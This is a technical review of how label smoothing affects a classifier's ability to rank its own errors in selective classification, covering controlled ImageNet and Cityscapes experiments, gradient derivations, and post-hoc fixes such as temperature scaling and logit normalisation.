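Released models differ in many ways at once. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM differ in architecture, size and training recipe. ViT-B/32-SAM was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find weights at which small changes do not raise the loss much. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain why one model ranks its errors better.

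Models within a family differ in fewer ways, but their accuracy usually changes together with their size. Among the XCiT models trained without distillation, AUROC fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.68) and as parameter count rose (−0.79). The survey cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of size.

Matched pairs of models are better evidence, but released models rarely match exactly. Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of ViTs trained with the DeiT3 recipe to measure the effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of photographs. Pretraining raised AUROC by an average of only 0.0016. They describe the models in each pair as identical apart from pretraining, but their list of training settings also shows differences in the loss, data augmentation and label smoothing. The small average change could therefore combine several effects that partly cancel out.

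One result in the survey suggests that label smoothing may weaken the ranking. Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models, and those that benefited tended to need a temperature below 1, which raises a model's confidence in its top prediction. These models had therefore been underconfident. Label smoothing could explain this because it trains models to be less confident, but other parts of a recipe can cause underconfidence too. Training the same model with and without smoothing would test whether it harms the ranking.

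### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target for each example gives probability 1 to the labelled class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2016, mixes this target with equal probabilities for all classes. If $y$ is the labelled class, $K$ the number of classes and $\alpha$ the smoothing level, the target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}\{k = y\} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

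With five classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class gets a probability of 0.92 and each of the others gets 0.02. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. The labelled class gets slightly more than $1-\alpha$ because smoothing spreads $\alpha$ equally over all classes, including the labelled one.

The model then minimises cross-entropy against these targets. For a single example, the loss is

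$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \ln \pi_k = (1-\alpha)\left(-\ln \pi_y\right) + \alpha\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln \pi_k\right)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with a reduced weight. The second is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability, so it discourages extreme predictions. Xia and colleagues describe the combination as weaker supervision from the data plus regularisation, a penalty meant to prevent overfitting.

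For instance, take two predictions for an example with five classes, both of which favour the labelled class:

| Prediction | Labelled class | Each other class | Ordinary cross-entropy | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.390 |
| Extreme | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.556 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lower for the extreme prediction, but the smoothed loss is lowest for the moderate one, which matches the target exactly. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed loss for one image is lowest when the labelled class's logit is about 9.1 above all the others. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as that gap grows and the labelled class's probability approaches 1.

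Smoothing thus limits the growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues observed in networks that had already fitted their training data. It often improves accuracy and can improve calibration. But the target is equally soft for every training example, so it contains no information about which examples are hard.

### Training runs that change only the smoothing level

Fei Zhu and colleagues observed that label smoothing harmed selective classification in convolutional image classifiers at a single smoothing level. Xia and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this observation across more architectures, tasks and smoothing levels. Within each experiment, the training runs differed only in the smoothing level $\alpha$.

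For ImageNet, Xia and colleagues trained two networks from scratch, a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, for 300 epochs. They trained the transformer with sharpness-aware minimisation because a ViT trained from scratch without heavy augmentation otherwise has poor accuracy. Both recipes augmented the images only by random cropping, resizing and flipping. They left out Mixup and CutMix because both change the labels, which would have interfered with the comparison. They kept the last checkpoint of each run instead of the most accurate one, so checkpoint selection can't explain the results. They measured the risk-coverage curves on 40,000 of ImageNet's validation images, with the MSP as the confidence score.

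Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at and near full coverage, but as coverage decreased, the smoothed models soon had higher selective risk than the models trained on ordinary cross-entropy. Stronger smoothing increased this disadvantage. A user who can send more than a few doubtful images to a person would therefore prefer the model trained without smoothing.

The difference was largest under strict limits on errors. With selective risk held to 1%, all the smoothed ImageNet models had coverage close to zero. To answer on 1% of the 40,000 images within this limit, a model can make at most four mistakes among its 400 most confident predictions. A few errors can therefore change the exact coverage, as in the cervical screening example. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the failure, because it occurred in both architectures and at every smoothing level tested, and the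 curves had already separated at much higher coverage.

The third main experiment used semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Xia and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network built on a ResNet-101, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They tested every model on the same sample of 5,000 labelled pixels from each of 400 images. Label smoothing again harmed selective classification, and the harm increased with the amount of smoothing.

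In one street scene, a network trained with label smoothing and one trained on ordinary cross-entropy both labelled part of a pavement as road. The cross-entropy network gave these pixels low confidence relative to the rest, so a threshold could have rejected them. The label-smoothed network ranked them among its most confident predictions, which would have given a driving system that relied on its confidence no warning of the mistake.

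Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing did similar harm when they replaced the MSP with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, or with a score based on the sum of the squared probabilities. They attribute the damage to how smoothing changes the largest logit during training, and they found that normalising the logits after training recovers much of the lost performance.

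These runs show that a training ingredient can improve top-1 accuracy and worsen error ranking in the same network. Someone who compared the models only at full coverage, as PyTorch did for its revised ResNet-50 recipe, would see the small accuracy gain and choose label smoothing.

### Smaller tests and their limits

Xia and colleagues also ran tests on smaller image, tabular and text datasets. On CIFAR-100, they trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Smoothing again worsened the risk-coverage curve, but it did not improve top-1 accuracy. This result supports the claim that smoothing harms ranking, but it does not show a recipe improving accuracy while weakening ranking.

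Label smoothing also worsened AURC on tabular data, while accuracy stayed very similar. Xia and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers to predict one of two outcomes, using records from a bank's marketing campaign and from visitors to an online shop. The effect was weaker than on images, which they suggest may be because a network can fit such simple data well almost everywhere. They had already kept 80% of the records for testing to give the networks less to learn from.

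They warn that the tabular curves are imprecise, because the networks made few errors and another training run could give a different result. The smoothing was also far stronger than usual. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and two classes, the targets become 0.7 and 0.3, whereas the common setting of 0.1 gives 0.95 and 0.05. The tests therefore do not show how much ordinary smoothing would harm a two-class model.

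Xia and colleagues tested the same strong smoothing on LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident predictions, and its AURC was worse. This is a clearer example of the conflict between accuracy and selective classification than the tabular tests.

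*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested smoothing against a different standard, namely whether a model is more uncertain about items on which human annotators disagree. Smoothing barely affected the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement, which was 0.487 without smoothing and between 0.446 and 0.489 across the smoothing levels tested. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ did bring the predicted probabilities closer to the spread of human answers, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.226 to 0.175.

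That result shows that smoothing can leave some useful orderings of a model's uncertainty intact. It is consistent with the risk-coverage experiments, because a model can be right about an item that divides annotators and confidently wrong about one on which they all agree.

The controlled experiments are limited mainly by their training recipes, which were much simpler than those used for most released models. Xia and colleagues tested only a few architectures, and none of the ImageNet runs combined label smoothing with Mixup, CutMix or very long training. Torchvision's full recipe uses all three, and smoothing might do more or less harm as part of it. The experiments show that smoothing weakens error ranking under simple conditions, but not how much of EfficientNet-V2-XL's poor error ranking comes from smoothing.

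To connect their experiments with released models, Xia and colleagues checked public training code. Several of the families trained with label smoothing, including EfficientNet-V2, had performed poorly in selective classification. Xia and colleagues did not check every model in the surveys. Label smoothing is also common, so its use in weak models is only modest evidence unless the strong models were trained without it.

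### Whether the best ViTs used label smoothing

The ViTs with the best uncertainty ranking in the 2023 survey are a natural test of whether accuracy-driven recipes weaken error ranking, but researchers disagree about how these models were trained. Galil and colleagues list the settings of seven ViT recipes. According to their list, the three that produced models with excellent ranking and calibration all used label smoothing.

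| ViT recipe | Label smoothing, as listed | CutMix | Batch size | Among the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| Tuned augmentation and regularisation | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| DeiT | 0.1 | yes | 1,024 | no |
| DeiT3 | none | yes | 2,048 | no |
| DeiT3 with pretraining | 0.1 | yes | 2,048 | no |
| torchvision | 0.11 | yes | 512 | no |

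If the list is right, the three best recipes used smoothing and the only recipe without it was not among the best, so smoothing cannot explain why some ViTs rank their errors so much better than others. It would also mean that a smoothed model can rank its errors very well when other parts of its training are favourable.

Xia and colleagues dispute the entries for the best recipes. They searched the original papers and the public code and found no confirmation that these ViTs used label smoothing. Its absence from the papers is weak evidence, since the EfficientNet papers do not mention smoothing either, even though EfficientNet's code includes it. The lack of confirmation in the code is stronger evidence, but the ViTs may still have been trained with smoothing.

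Even if Xia and colleagues are right, label smoothing would not explain the whole pattern, because DeiT3 without pretraining didn't use it and still fell short of the best. DeiT3 did use CutMix and Mixup, though, which also change the training targets. This uncertainty doesn't affect the controlled runs, which compare the same small ViT with and without smoothing.

Galil and colleagues could not explain why the best recipes succeeded. They ruled out pretraining as the main cause because the ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimisation were not pretrained and still ranked their errors very well. They also considered advanced augmentation an unlikely explanation because the best recipes mostly did not use it. They still suspected only batch size, the number of images in each training step, but doubted that it could account for such a large gap. However, CutMix separates the two groups in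 their list just as completely, since all four weaker recipes used it and none of the best three did. With only seven recipes, the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of omitting CutMix from that of larger batches.

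## How label smoothing disturbs the ranking

Smoothed targets keep the inputs in the same order of confidence, so a network that fit them perfectly would rank its errors as well as it would without smoothing. Xia and colleagues therefore attribute the harm in their controlled experiments to imperfect fit. A real network gives the same confidence to some predictions that have very different chances of being right, and smoothing affects those predictions differently during training.

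### The suppression gradient

During training, the optimiser works out how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. This rate of change is the gradient. A positive gradient pushes the logit down and a negative one pushes it up. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Averaged over the labels an input could have, where class $k$ has true probability $q_k$, ordinary cross-entropy gives

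$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - q_k$$

and label smoothing gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - (1-\alpha)\,q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing alone, $\alpha q_k - \alpha/K$. For the predicted class, $q_k$ is the chance that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra push on the largest logit, the suppression gradient, is therefore

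$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, smoothing pushes the top logit down by 0.085 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being right, but by only 0.03 when the chance is 40%. The size of this push doesn't depend on the network's own confidence, so if two predictions are made with equal confidence, the one more likely to be right has its top logit pushed down more.

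Suppose the network gives both of these predictions an MSP of 0.95:

| Chance of being right | Gradient without smoothing | Gradient with smoothing | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Difference between the two | 0.55 | 0.495 | |

With smoothing, the overconfident prediction still gets the stronger downward push, but the difference between the two pushes falls from 0.55 to 0.495. For any two inputs with the same MSP, smoothing shrinks this difference by the fraction $\alpha$, here a tenth. This would be harmless if training continued until the fit was perfect, but it can matter when the network falls short of a perfect fit, because the signal that separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones is then weaker relative to everything else that shapes the weights.

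Most datasets give each input a single label instead of a set of probabilities. The extra downward push on the top logit is then $\alpha - \alpha/K$ if the prediction matches the label and $-\alpha/K$ if it doesn't. In the example, smoothing pushes the top logit down by 0.09 when the prediction is right and up by 0.01 when it is wrong. If the prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the average downward push is again 0.085.

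The effect is easiest to see late in training, when the network has already fitted many examples. For a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.99, ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.01, so training keeps raising the confidence slightly. With smoothing, the target is only 0.91, so the gradient becomes 0.08 and training lowers the confidence instead. For a wrong prediction with the same MSP, the gradient hardly changes, from 0.99 to 0.98. Smoothing therefore limits confidence on examples the network has learned well, but does almost nothing extra to limit it on mistakes.

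### From training gradients to finished networks

This derivation concerns the logits of training examples, whereas a risk-coverage curve describes a trained network's predictions on new inputs. Applying the derivation to the curve requires some assumptions, because the optimiser changes weights shared by all inputs rather than setting each input's logits directly. The network must have learned features that distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones, so that label smoothing restrains its logits on easy test inputs as it does on easy training examples, and restrains them less on inputs the network is likely to get wrong.

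The explanation also requires the extra push to leave a lasting difference. As a logit falls, its probability falls too, and the rest of the gradient starts to push it back up. In a perfectly fitted network, these forces balance at the smoothed target, and the original order returns. The difference lasts only if real networks miss that balance by different amounts on different inputs. A network that classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly also has few mistakes from which to learn how they differ from correct predictions. We need evidence from trained networks to test the explanation, because the algebra doesn't resolve these issues.

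To check for the suppression in the logits, Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions that had the same MSP. In the networks trained with label smoothing, the wrong predictions had larger top logits than the right ones. The networks trained on ordinary cross-entropy showed no such difference.

The MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, so two predictions can have the same MSP and different top logits. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.6, and the logits for each input average zero. If the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.4 equally, the top logit is about 7.3. If a single rival class has 0.39 and the other 998 share 0.01 equally, the top logit is about 11. Both predictions rank as equally reliable under the MSP.

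One would expect this pattern if smoothing had held down the top logits of correct predictions more than those of wrong ones. The pattern also explains why dividing each input's logits by their overall size after training can undo much of the damage. It does not prove that the suppression gradient caused the difference, because any process that left the smoothed networks' errors with one strong rival class, and their correct answers with none, could produce the same pattern.

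In a second test, Xia and colleagues combined their ImageNet test photographs with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes, and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions (9,088). The networks had been trained only on photographs, so a good confidence score should have kept most of their mistakes on drawings out of this group.

| Network | Errors accepted, α = 0 | Errors accepted, α = 0.3 |
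|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 168 (1.8%) | 905 (10.0%) |
| ViT-S-16 | 125 (1.4%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Most of the ResNet-50's additional errors came from the sketches. The error counts depend on accuracy as well as ranking, but smoothing changed accuracy on photographs only slightly, while errors among the most confident answers rose fivefold, a far larger change. The smoothing setting of 0.3 is three times the usual one, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its normal size.

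The assumption about new inputs also matters most for the sketches. The network was never trained on sketches, so any difference in how it treats them must come from what it learned on photographs. The smoothed network may limit its confidence when it detects the features of a typical photograph, but not when a drawing lacks some of those features. The error counts are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

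The suppression gradient also grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and in the main controlled experiments stronger smoothing did more harm. The evidence makes the explanation plausible and gives it some empirical support. A more direct test would be to change the suppression itself and check whether the ranking improves. Researchers have proposed two changes to the loss that would alter the suppression, though for other purposes.

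### Reversing the sign

If positive smoothing suppresses right predictions too much, a negative smoothing level $\alpha$ should do the opposite. With $\alpha = -0.1$ and ten classes, the extra push raises the top logit by 0.085 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being right and by 0.03 when it has a 40% chance. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed negative label smoothing as a remedy for training data with many wrong labels. With three classes and $\alpha = -0.3$, the target is 1.2 for the labelled class and −0.1 for each of the others.

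These targets make training unstable because no softmax output can reach them. With two classes and a smoothing level of −0.25, the target for the labelled class is 1.125. Even when the network gives that class a probability of 1, the gradient is still −0.125, so training keeps driving the logits apart. The loss also has no minimum, because it falls with the logarithm of the other class's probability, which decreases without limit as that probability approaches zero. On a two-class dataset with clean labels, Wei and colleagues recorded an average loss of 0.18 without smoothing, −37 at a level of −0.25 and −333 at −0.67. Xia and colleagues discuss this instability as an obstacle to using negative smoothing for selective classification.

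Wrong labels can make negative smoothing stable again. If a random 10% of labels in a two-class dataset are flipped, a level of −0.25 gives average targets of exactly 1 and 0, which cancels the noise. Wei and colleagues measured a loss of 0.198 with this setup, close to the 0.18 for clean labels. Negative smoothing also improved accuracy when label noise was high. On CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise, accuracy was 77.4% at a level of −6 and 75.3% without smoothing. But on the CIFAR datasets, training with negative smoothing from the start often got stuck at a poor solution. Wei and colleagues found that training on ordinary cross-entropy first and switching later helped, and they reported the better result of the two approaches.

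Wei and colleagues also report that negative smoothing raised confidence on right predictions and lowered it on wrong ones. This does not show that it improves error ranking, because they measure confidence as the probability of the *labelled* class minus the average probability of the others. When a network confidently predicts a wrong class, the labelled class gets almost no probability, so this measure is very low even though the MSP, the score a user would see, could be close to 1. Wei and colleagues warn that negative smoothing may make a network confident in its wrong predictions too.

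### Penalising the largest logit

The other change keeps the penalty but moves it to a different logit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, start from the term that label smoothing adds to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\alpha\left(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right)$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the labelled class. The term penalises the network for raising that logit above the average logit, and its gradient is the one-label version of the suppression that Xia and colleagues derived. Zhou and colleagues split the term into two parts. The first covers classes whose logits are below $z_y$ and restrains confidence in the labelled class. The second covers classes whose logits are above $z_y$, which exist only when the prediction is wrong. They call the second part "error amplification" because reducing it means widening the gap between those logits and $z_y$.

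The name is slightly too strong for the effect, because the ordinary part of the loss pulls in the opposite direction and is always stronger when the prediction is wrong. Training with label smoothing still raises the labelled logit and lowers the wrong top logit, but less strongly than training without it.

MaxSup replaces $z_y$ in the formula with the largest logit. When the prediction is right, this changes nothing, because the labelled logit is already the largest. When it is wrong, the penalty falls on the logit of the wrongly predicted class. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, MaxSup pushes the top logit down by 0.09 in both cases, whereas label smoothing pushes it down by 0.09 when the prediction is right and up by 0.01 when it is wrong. In the earlier example of two predictions with an MSP of 0.95, the gradients become 0.09 and 0.64, which restores the full difference of 0.55. If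 the suppression gradient causes the harm to the ranking, MaxSup should avoid that harm while still restraining confidence.

Zhou and colleagues tested MaxSup mainly by accuracy. On ImageNet they trained convolutional networks and the transformer DeiT-Small, without Mixup or CutMix. They also measured how much image features varied within each class, and how well a simple classifier built on ResNet-50 features could sort CIFAR-10 images.

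| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | DeiT-Small accuracy | Variation within classes, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 accuracy from ResNet-50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 76.41% | 74.39% | 0.331 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 76.91% | 76.08% | 0.254 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 77.69% | 76.49% | 0.300 | 81.0% |

MaxSup was the most accurate on both networks. The accuracy figures are averages over repeated runs, which differed by much less than MaxSup's gain on the ResNet-50. It is less clear that the gain comes from removing error amplification. In a separate comparison on DeiT-Small, label smoothing reached 75.91% and a version that kept only the first part of the term reached 75.98%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. But adding only the error-amplification part to ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 74.21% to 73.63%.

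Zhou and colleagues present MaxSup as a cure for overconfident mistakes, but they report no AURC, AUROC or risk-coverage curve, so their results don't show how well it ranks errors. The closest evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. MaxSup had an ECE of 0.145 there, compared with 0.158 for label smoothing and 0.260 for ordinary cross-entropy training, while label smoothing had the lowest cross-entropy (1.476, against 1.770 for MaxSup). Running the risk-coverage comparison on MaxSup networks would take little effort, and it would test the suppression account more directly than anything Xia and colleagues did.

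### Better calibration and lost information

Label smoothing kept its good reputation partly because it often improves calibration. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) provides the best-known evidence. It compares the calibration error of networks trained with and without smoothing, and applies temperature scaling to the networks trained without it.

| Task | ECE without smoothing | ECE without smoothing, after temperature scaling | ECE with smoothing |
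|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error in each case. Temperature scaling removed slightly more every time and required no change to the training. On the translation task, the network trained without smoothing had a lower cross-entropy at every temperature tested. If smoothing had changed only the overall level of confidence, some temperature should have let the smoothed network match it. This suggests that the smoothed network's probabilities contained less information about the correct word, even though its translations were better.

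Minderer and colleagues later argued that smoothing makes models artificially underconfident and doesn't generally improve their underlying calibration. Among the models they tested, those trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling. The best amount of smoothing depended on how badly the test images were corrupted, because the underconfidence from smoothing happens to offset the overconfidence that corruption causes. They concluded that, for calibration, it is better to train without smoothing and apply temperature scaling afterwards. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes smoothing as a standard tool for improving calibration, but notes that it can cause problems in selective classification.

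Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing removes information from a network's features. They took images from three classes at a time and plotted the activations of the last layer before the logits. The images of each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing and a much tighter one with it, and the tight clusters were all about the same distance apart. Smoothing has this effect because it gives all the incorrect classes the same target. This encourages a fixed gap between the labelled logit and every other logit, whereas ordinary training lets the gaps vary from image to image. As a result, the smoothed network had almost lost information that the ordinary network kept, such as how much a particular poodle resembled a tench (a fish).

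They first noticed the loss in knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout, another form of regularisation, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its outputs gave the student less information to learn from, and the student's error rate was 0.91%.

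To measure the loss of information, they estimated the mutual information between training images from two classes and the difference between the two corresponding logits. Mutual information is how much one quantity reveals about another. It rose quickly early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. By the later stages it was only slightly above one bit, just enough to identify which of the two classes an image belongs to.

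This could affect error ranking, because a network has to distinguish a typical poodle from an odd one to rank its answers well. If every image it classifies as a poodle has nearly the same features, those features provide little information for the confidence score to reflect that difference. Zhou and colleagues measured smaller variation within classes on both training and validation images, which is consistent with this.

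But the lost information isn't necessarily about errors. Müller and colleagues estimated mutual information only on training images. On CIFAR-100 validation images, one of the tight clusters spread out towards the centre of the plot, which they interpreted as the full range of confidence levels. The smoothed network's confidence could therefore still vary on new images, but they didn't check whether it was lower on the images the network misclassified. The drop in transfer accuracy from 81.4% to 74.6% is also an unreliable measure of the damage. When Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for the simple classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7% without smoothing and 90.1% with it.

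Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, gives a more favourable account of the same loss. An information bottleneck compresses the input as far as possible while keeping what helps to predict the label. Kudo shows that label smoothing approximates the best such compression, and finds in experiments that smoothed networks become insensitive to input features that carry no information about the label. On this view, smoothing discards mostly irrelevant detail, which could well improve accuracy.

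The result assumes that the network is flexible enough and that identical inputs never have conflicting labels. The first assumption rules out the imperfect fit that Xia and colleagues' explanation depends on. The second excludes inputs whose labels are inherently uncertain, such as a blurred photograph that could show either of two breeds. Detail that doesn't help predict the label under these assumptions may still help a real network detect that an image is unusual and that its answer is less likely to be right.

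## The case for training for accuracy and repairing the confidence score afterwards

The MSP is only one way to turn a model's logits into a confidence score. If the logits still contain information about which predictions are wrong, a better formula can recover it without retraining the model or lowering its accuracy. Cattelan and Silva, who make this case most fully, tested post-hoc methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that a simple replacement for the MSP repaired the models whose uncertainty ranking had been unusually poor for their accuracy. After the repair, the more accurate of two models was nearly always the better selective classifier. On this view, people can keep choosing training recipes by top-1 accuracy if they stop using the MSP by default.

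The approach also suits people who download a trained model and don't have the data or computing power to train another. Cattelan and Silva trace the approach to 1990, when Yann LeCun and colleagues used the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, in a system for reading handwritten postcodes.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. At temperature $T$, the MSP is

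$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)/T}}$$

Each class other than the top one adds a term to the denominator, and the term is larger the closer that class's logit is to the top one. Lowering $T$ shrinks every term, but proportionally more for classes with more distant logits. Two inputs can therefore swap places in the confidence ranking if one has a single class close to the top and the other has several more distant ones.

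| Input | Logits | Logit margin | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, −10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

At $T = 1$, B's two rivals together outweigh A's one close rival, so B has the lower confidence. The order reverses at a temperature of about 0.72. As $T$ falls further, the closest rival dominates the sum more, so the ranking approaches the one given by the logit margin. Which order is better depends on whether the model makes more mistakes on inputs like A or on inputs like B, and finding that out requires labelled data.

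People usually choose the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of held-out labels, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy. This corrects the general level of the probabilities, as calibration requires. Cattelan and Silva instead tried 300 temperatures between 0.01 and 3 and kept the one with the lowest AURC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. The two criteria can lead to quite different temperatures. The best temperature for AURC was generally below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme, even when that left them badly calibrated.

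### Logit normalisation

Unlike temperature scaling, logit normalisation gives each input its own divisor, based on the size of its logits. Cattelan and Silva's version works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled inputs that the model did not see in training.
2. For each input, subtract the mean of its logits from every logit, which centres them on zero.
3. Divide the centred logits by their $p$-norm, a measure of their overall size.
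4. Use the largest result as the confidence score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several whole-number values of $p$, up to about 10, and keep the value with the lowest AURC on the held-out inputs.
6. Compare this AURC with that of the MSP, and go back to the MSP if normalisation brings no clear gain.

If $\mu$ is the mean of the $K$ logits, the score is

$$g_p(z) = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \mu)}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

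Centring the logits and dividing them by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so every prediction stays the same. The method doesn't use the softmax, and $p$ is its only setting. A higher $p$ gives the largest logits more influence over the norm, much as a lower temperature gives them more influence over the MSP.

In the earlier example, two predictions from a 1,000-class network both had an MSP of 0.6, but one had a top logit of 7.3 and no strong rival, while the other had a top logit of 11 and one strong rival at 10.5. With $p = 5$, the first scores 1.00 because its other logits are all close to zero, so the norm is almost equal to the top logit. The second scores only 0.89 because the rival logit adds nearly as much to the norm as the top one.

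### Results on 84 ImageNet models

Cattelan and Silva tested all of torchvision's ImageNet classifiers and some from timm, mainly ones Galil and colleagues had singled out. They used 5,000 of ImageNet's validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

To compare models of different accuracy, they normalised the AURC:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

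Here $r$ is the model's error rate and $\text{AURC}^*$ is the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same predictions. A perfect confidence score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst AUROC in Galil and colleagues' survey, with VGG16, an older and less accurate convolutional network.

| Confidence score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
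| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit, not normalised | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, logit normalisation cut the normalised AURC by 62% and raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. Tuning the temperature for likelihood achieved about a third of that reduction, while tuning it for AURC achieved most of it. On VGG16, none of the methods tested improved on the MSP, and normalisation made the ranking slightly worse, which is why the method includes a fallback.

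The repair also changes which model is better under a strict error limit. With the MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach a 2% error rate at any coverage. With logit normalisation, it could classify 55.3% of images at that rate. ViT-B/32-SAM, which is less accurate but had been the better choice under such limits, reached 2% at only 36.2% coverage.

Normalised AURC fell by more than 0.01 for 58 of the 84 models. For one of them, a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 80.84%, it fell from 0.32 to 0.17. This model is almost certainly the one that PyTorch trained with its revised recipe. The improvement came from information already in the logits, so the recipe had left the MSP much worse at identifying errors than it could have been.

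After the repair, accuracy almost determined AURC, with a Spearman correlation very close to 1. Part of this correlation is expected, because AURC depends on accuracy and the models ranged from 57% to 89% accurate. But the more accurate models also tended to rank their predictions better after the repair, as shown by their lower normalised AURC, so their low AURC did not come from accuracy alone.

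Cattelan and Silva's figures imply that EfficientNet-V2-XL, at 85.6% accuracy, had an AURC of about 0.070 with the MSP, while ViT-B/16-SAM, a vision transformer with 80.2% accuracy, had about 0.049. The less accurate model was therefore the better selective classifier. Logit normalisation lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's AURC to about 0.034. Temperature scaling made almost no difference to the transformer, whose MSP already ranked its predictions well.

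### How much labelled data the repair needs

Logit normalisation came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet, or less than one for every two classes, and with fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. When the number of tuning images was cut from 5,000 to 500, its average gain in normalised AURC over all 84 models fell from 0.069 to 0.067, while the gain from temperature scaling tuned for AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Tuning logit normalisation only involves choosing among a few values of $p$, which leaves less room to overfit a small sample.

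These averages count any loss as zero, which assumes that the user always knows when to go back to the MSP. In practice, the user has to decide from the same small sample. If the model is 80% accurate, 500 images contain only about 100 errors, so some wrong decisions are likely where the difference is small. The choice of $p$ matters less. Using $p = 5$ for every model gave an average gain of 0.068, although $p = 2$ gave only 0.015.

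The logit margin needs no tuning and still achieved an average gain of 0.055. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested the margin on newer and larger models. On ImageNet, replacing the MSP with the margin reduced normalised AURC from 0.256 to 0.161 for EVA, a vision model trained on labelled images, and from 0.542 to 0.246 for a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

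The CLIP result may exaggerate the benefit. The MSP and the largest raw logit had the same normalised AURC on that model. This would happen if the softmax temperature were so high that all classes got nearly equal probabilities, which would make the MSP an unusually weak baseline. On a text task, classifying Amazon reviews, the MSP was slightly better than the margin, at 0.368 against 0.376. The margin is a good first thing to try, but finding out whether it helps still requires labelled examples.

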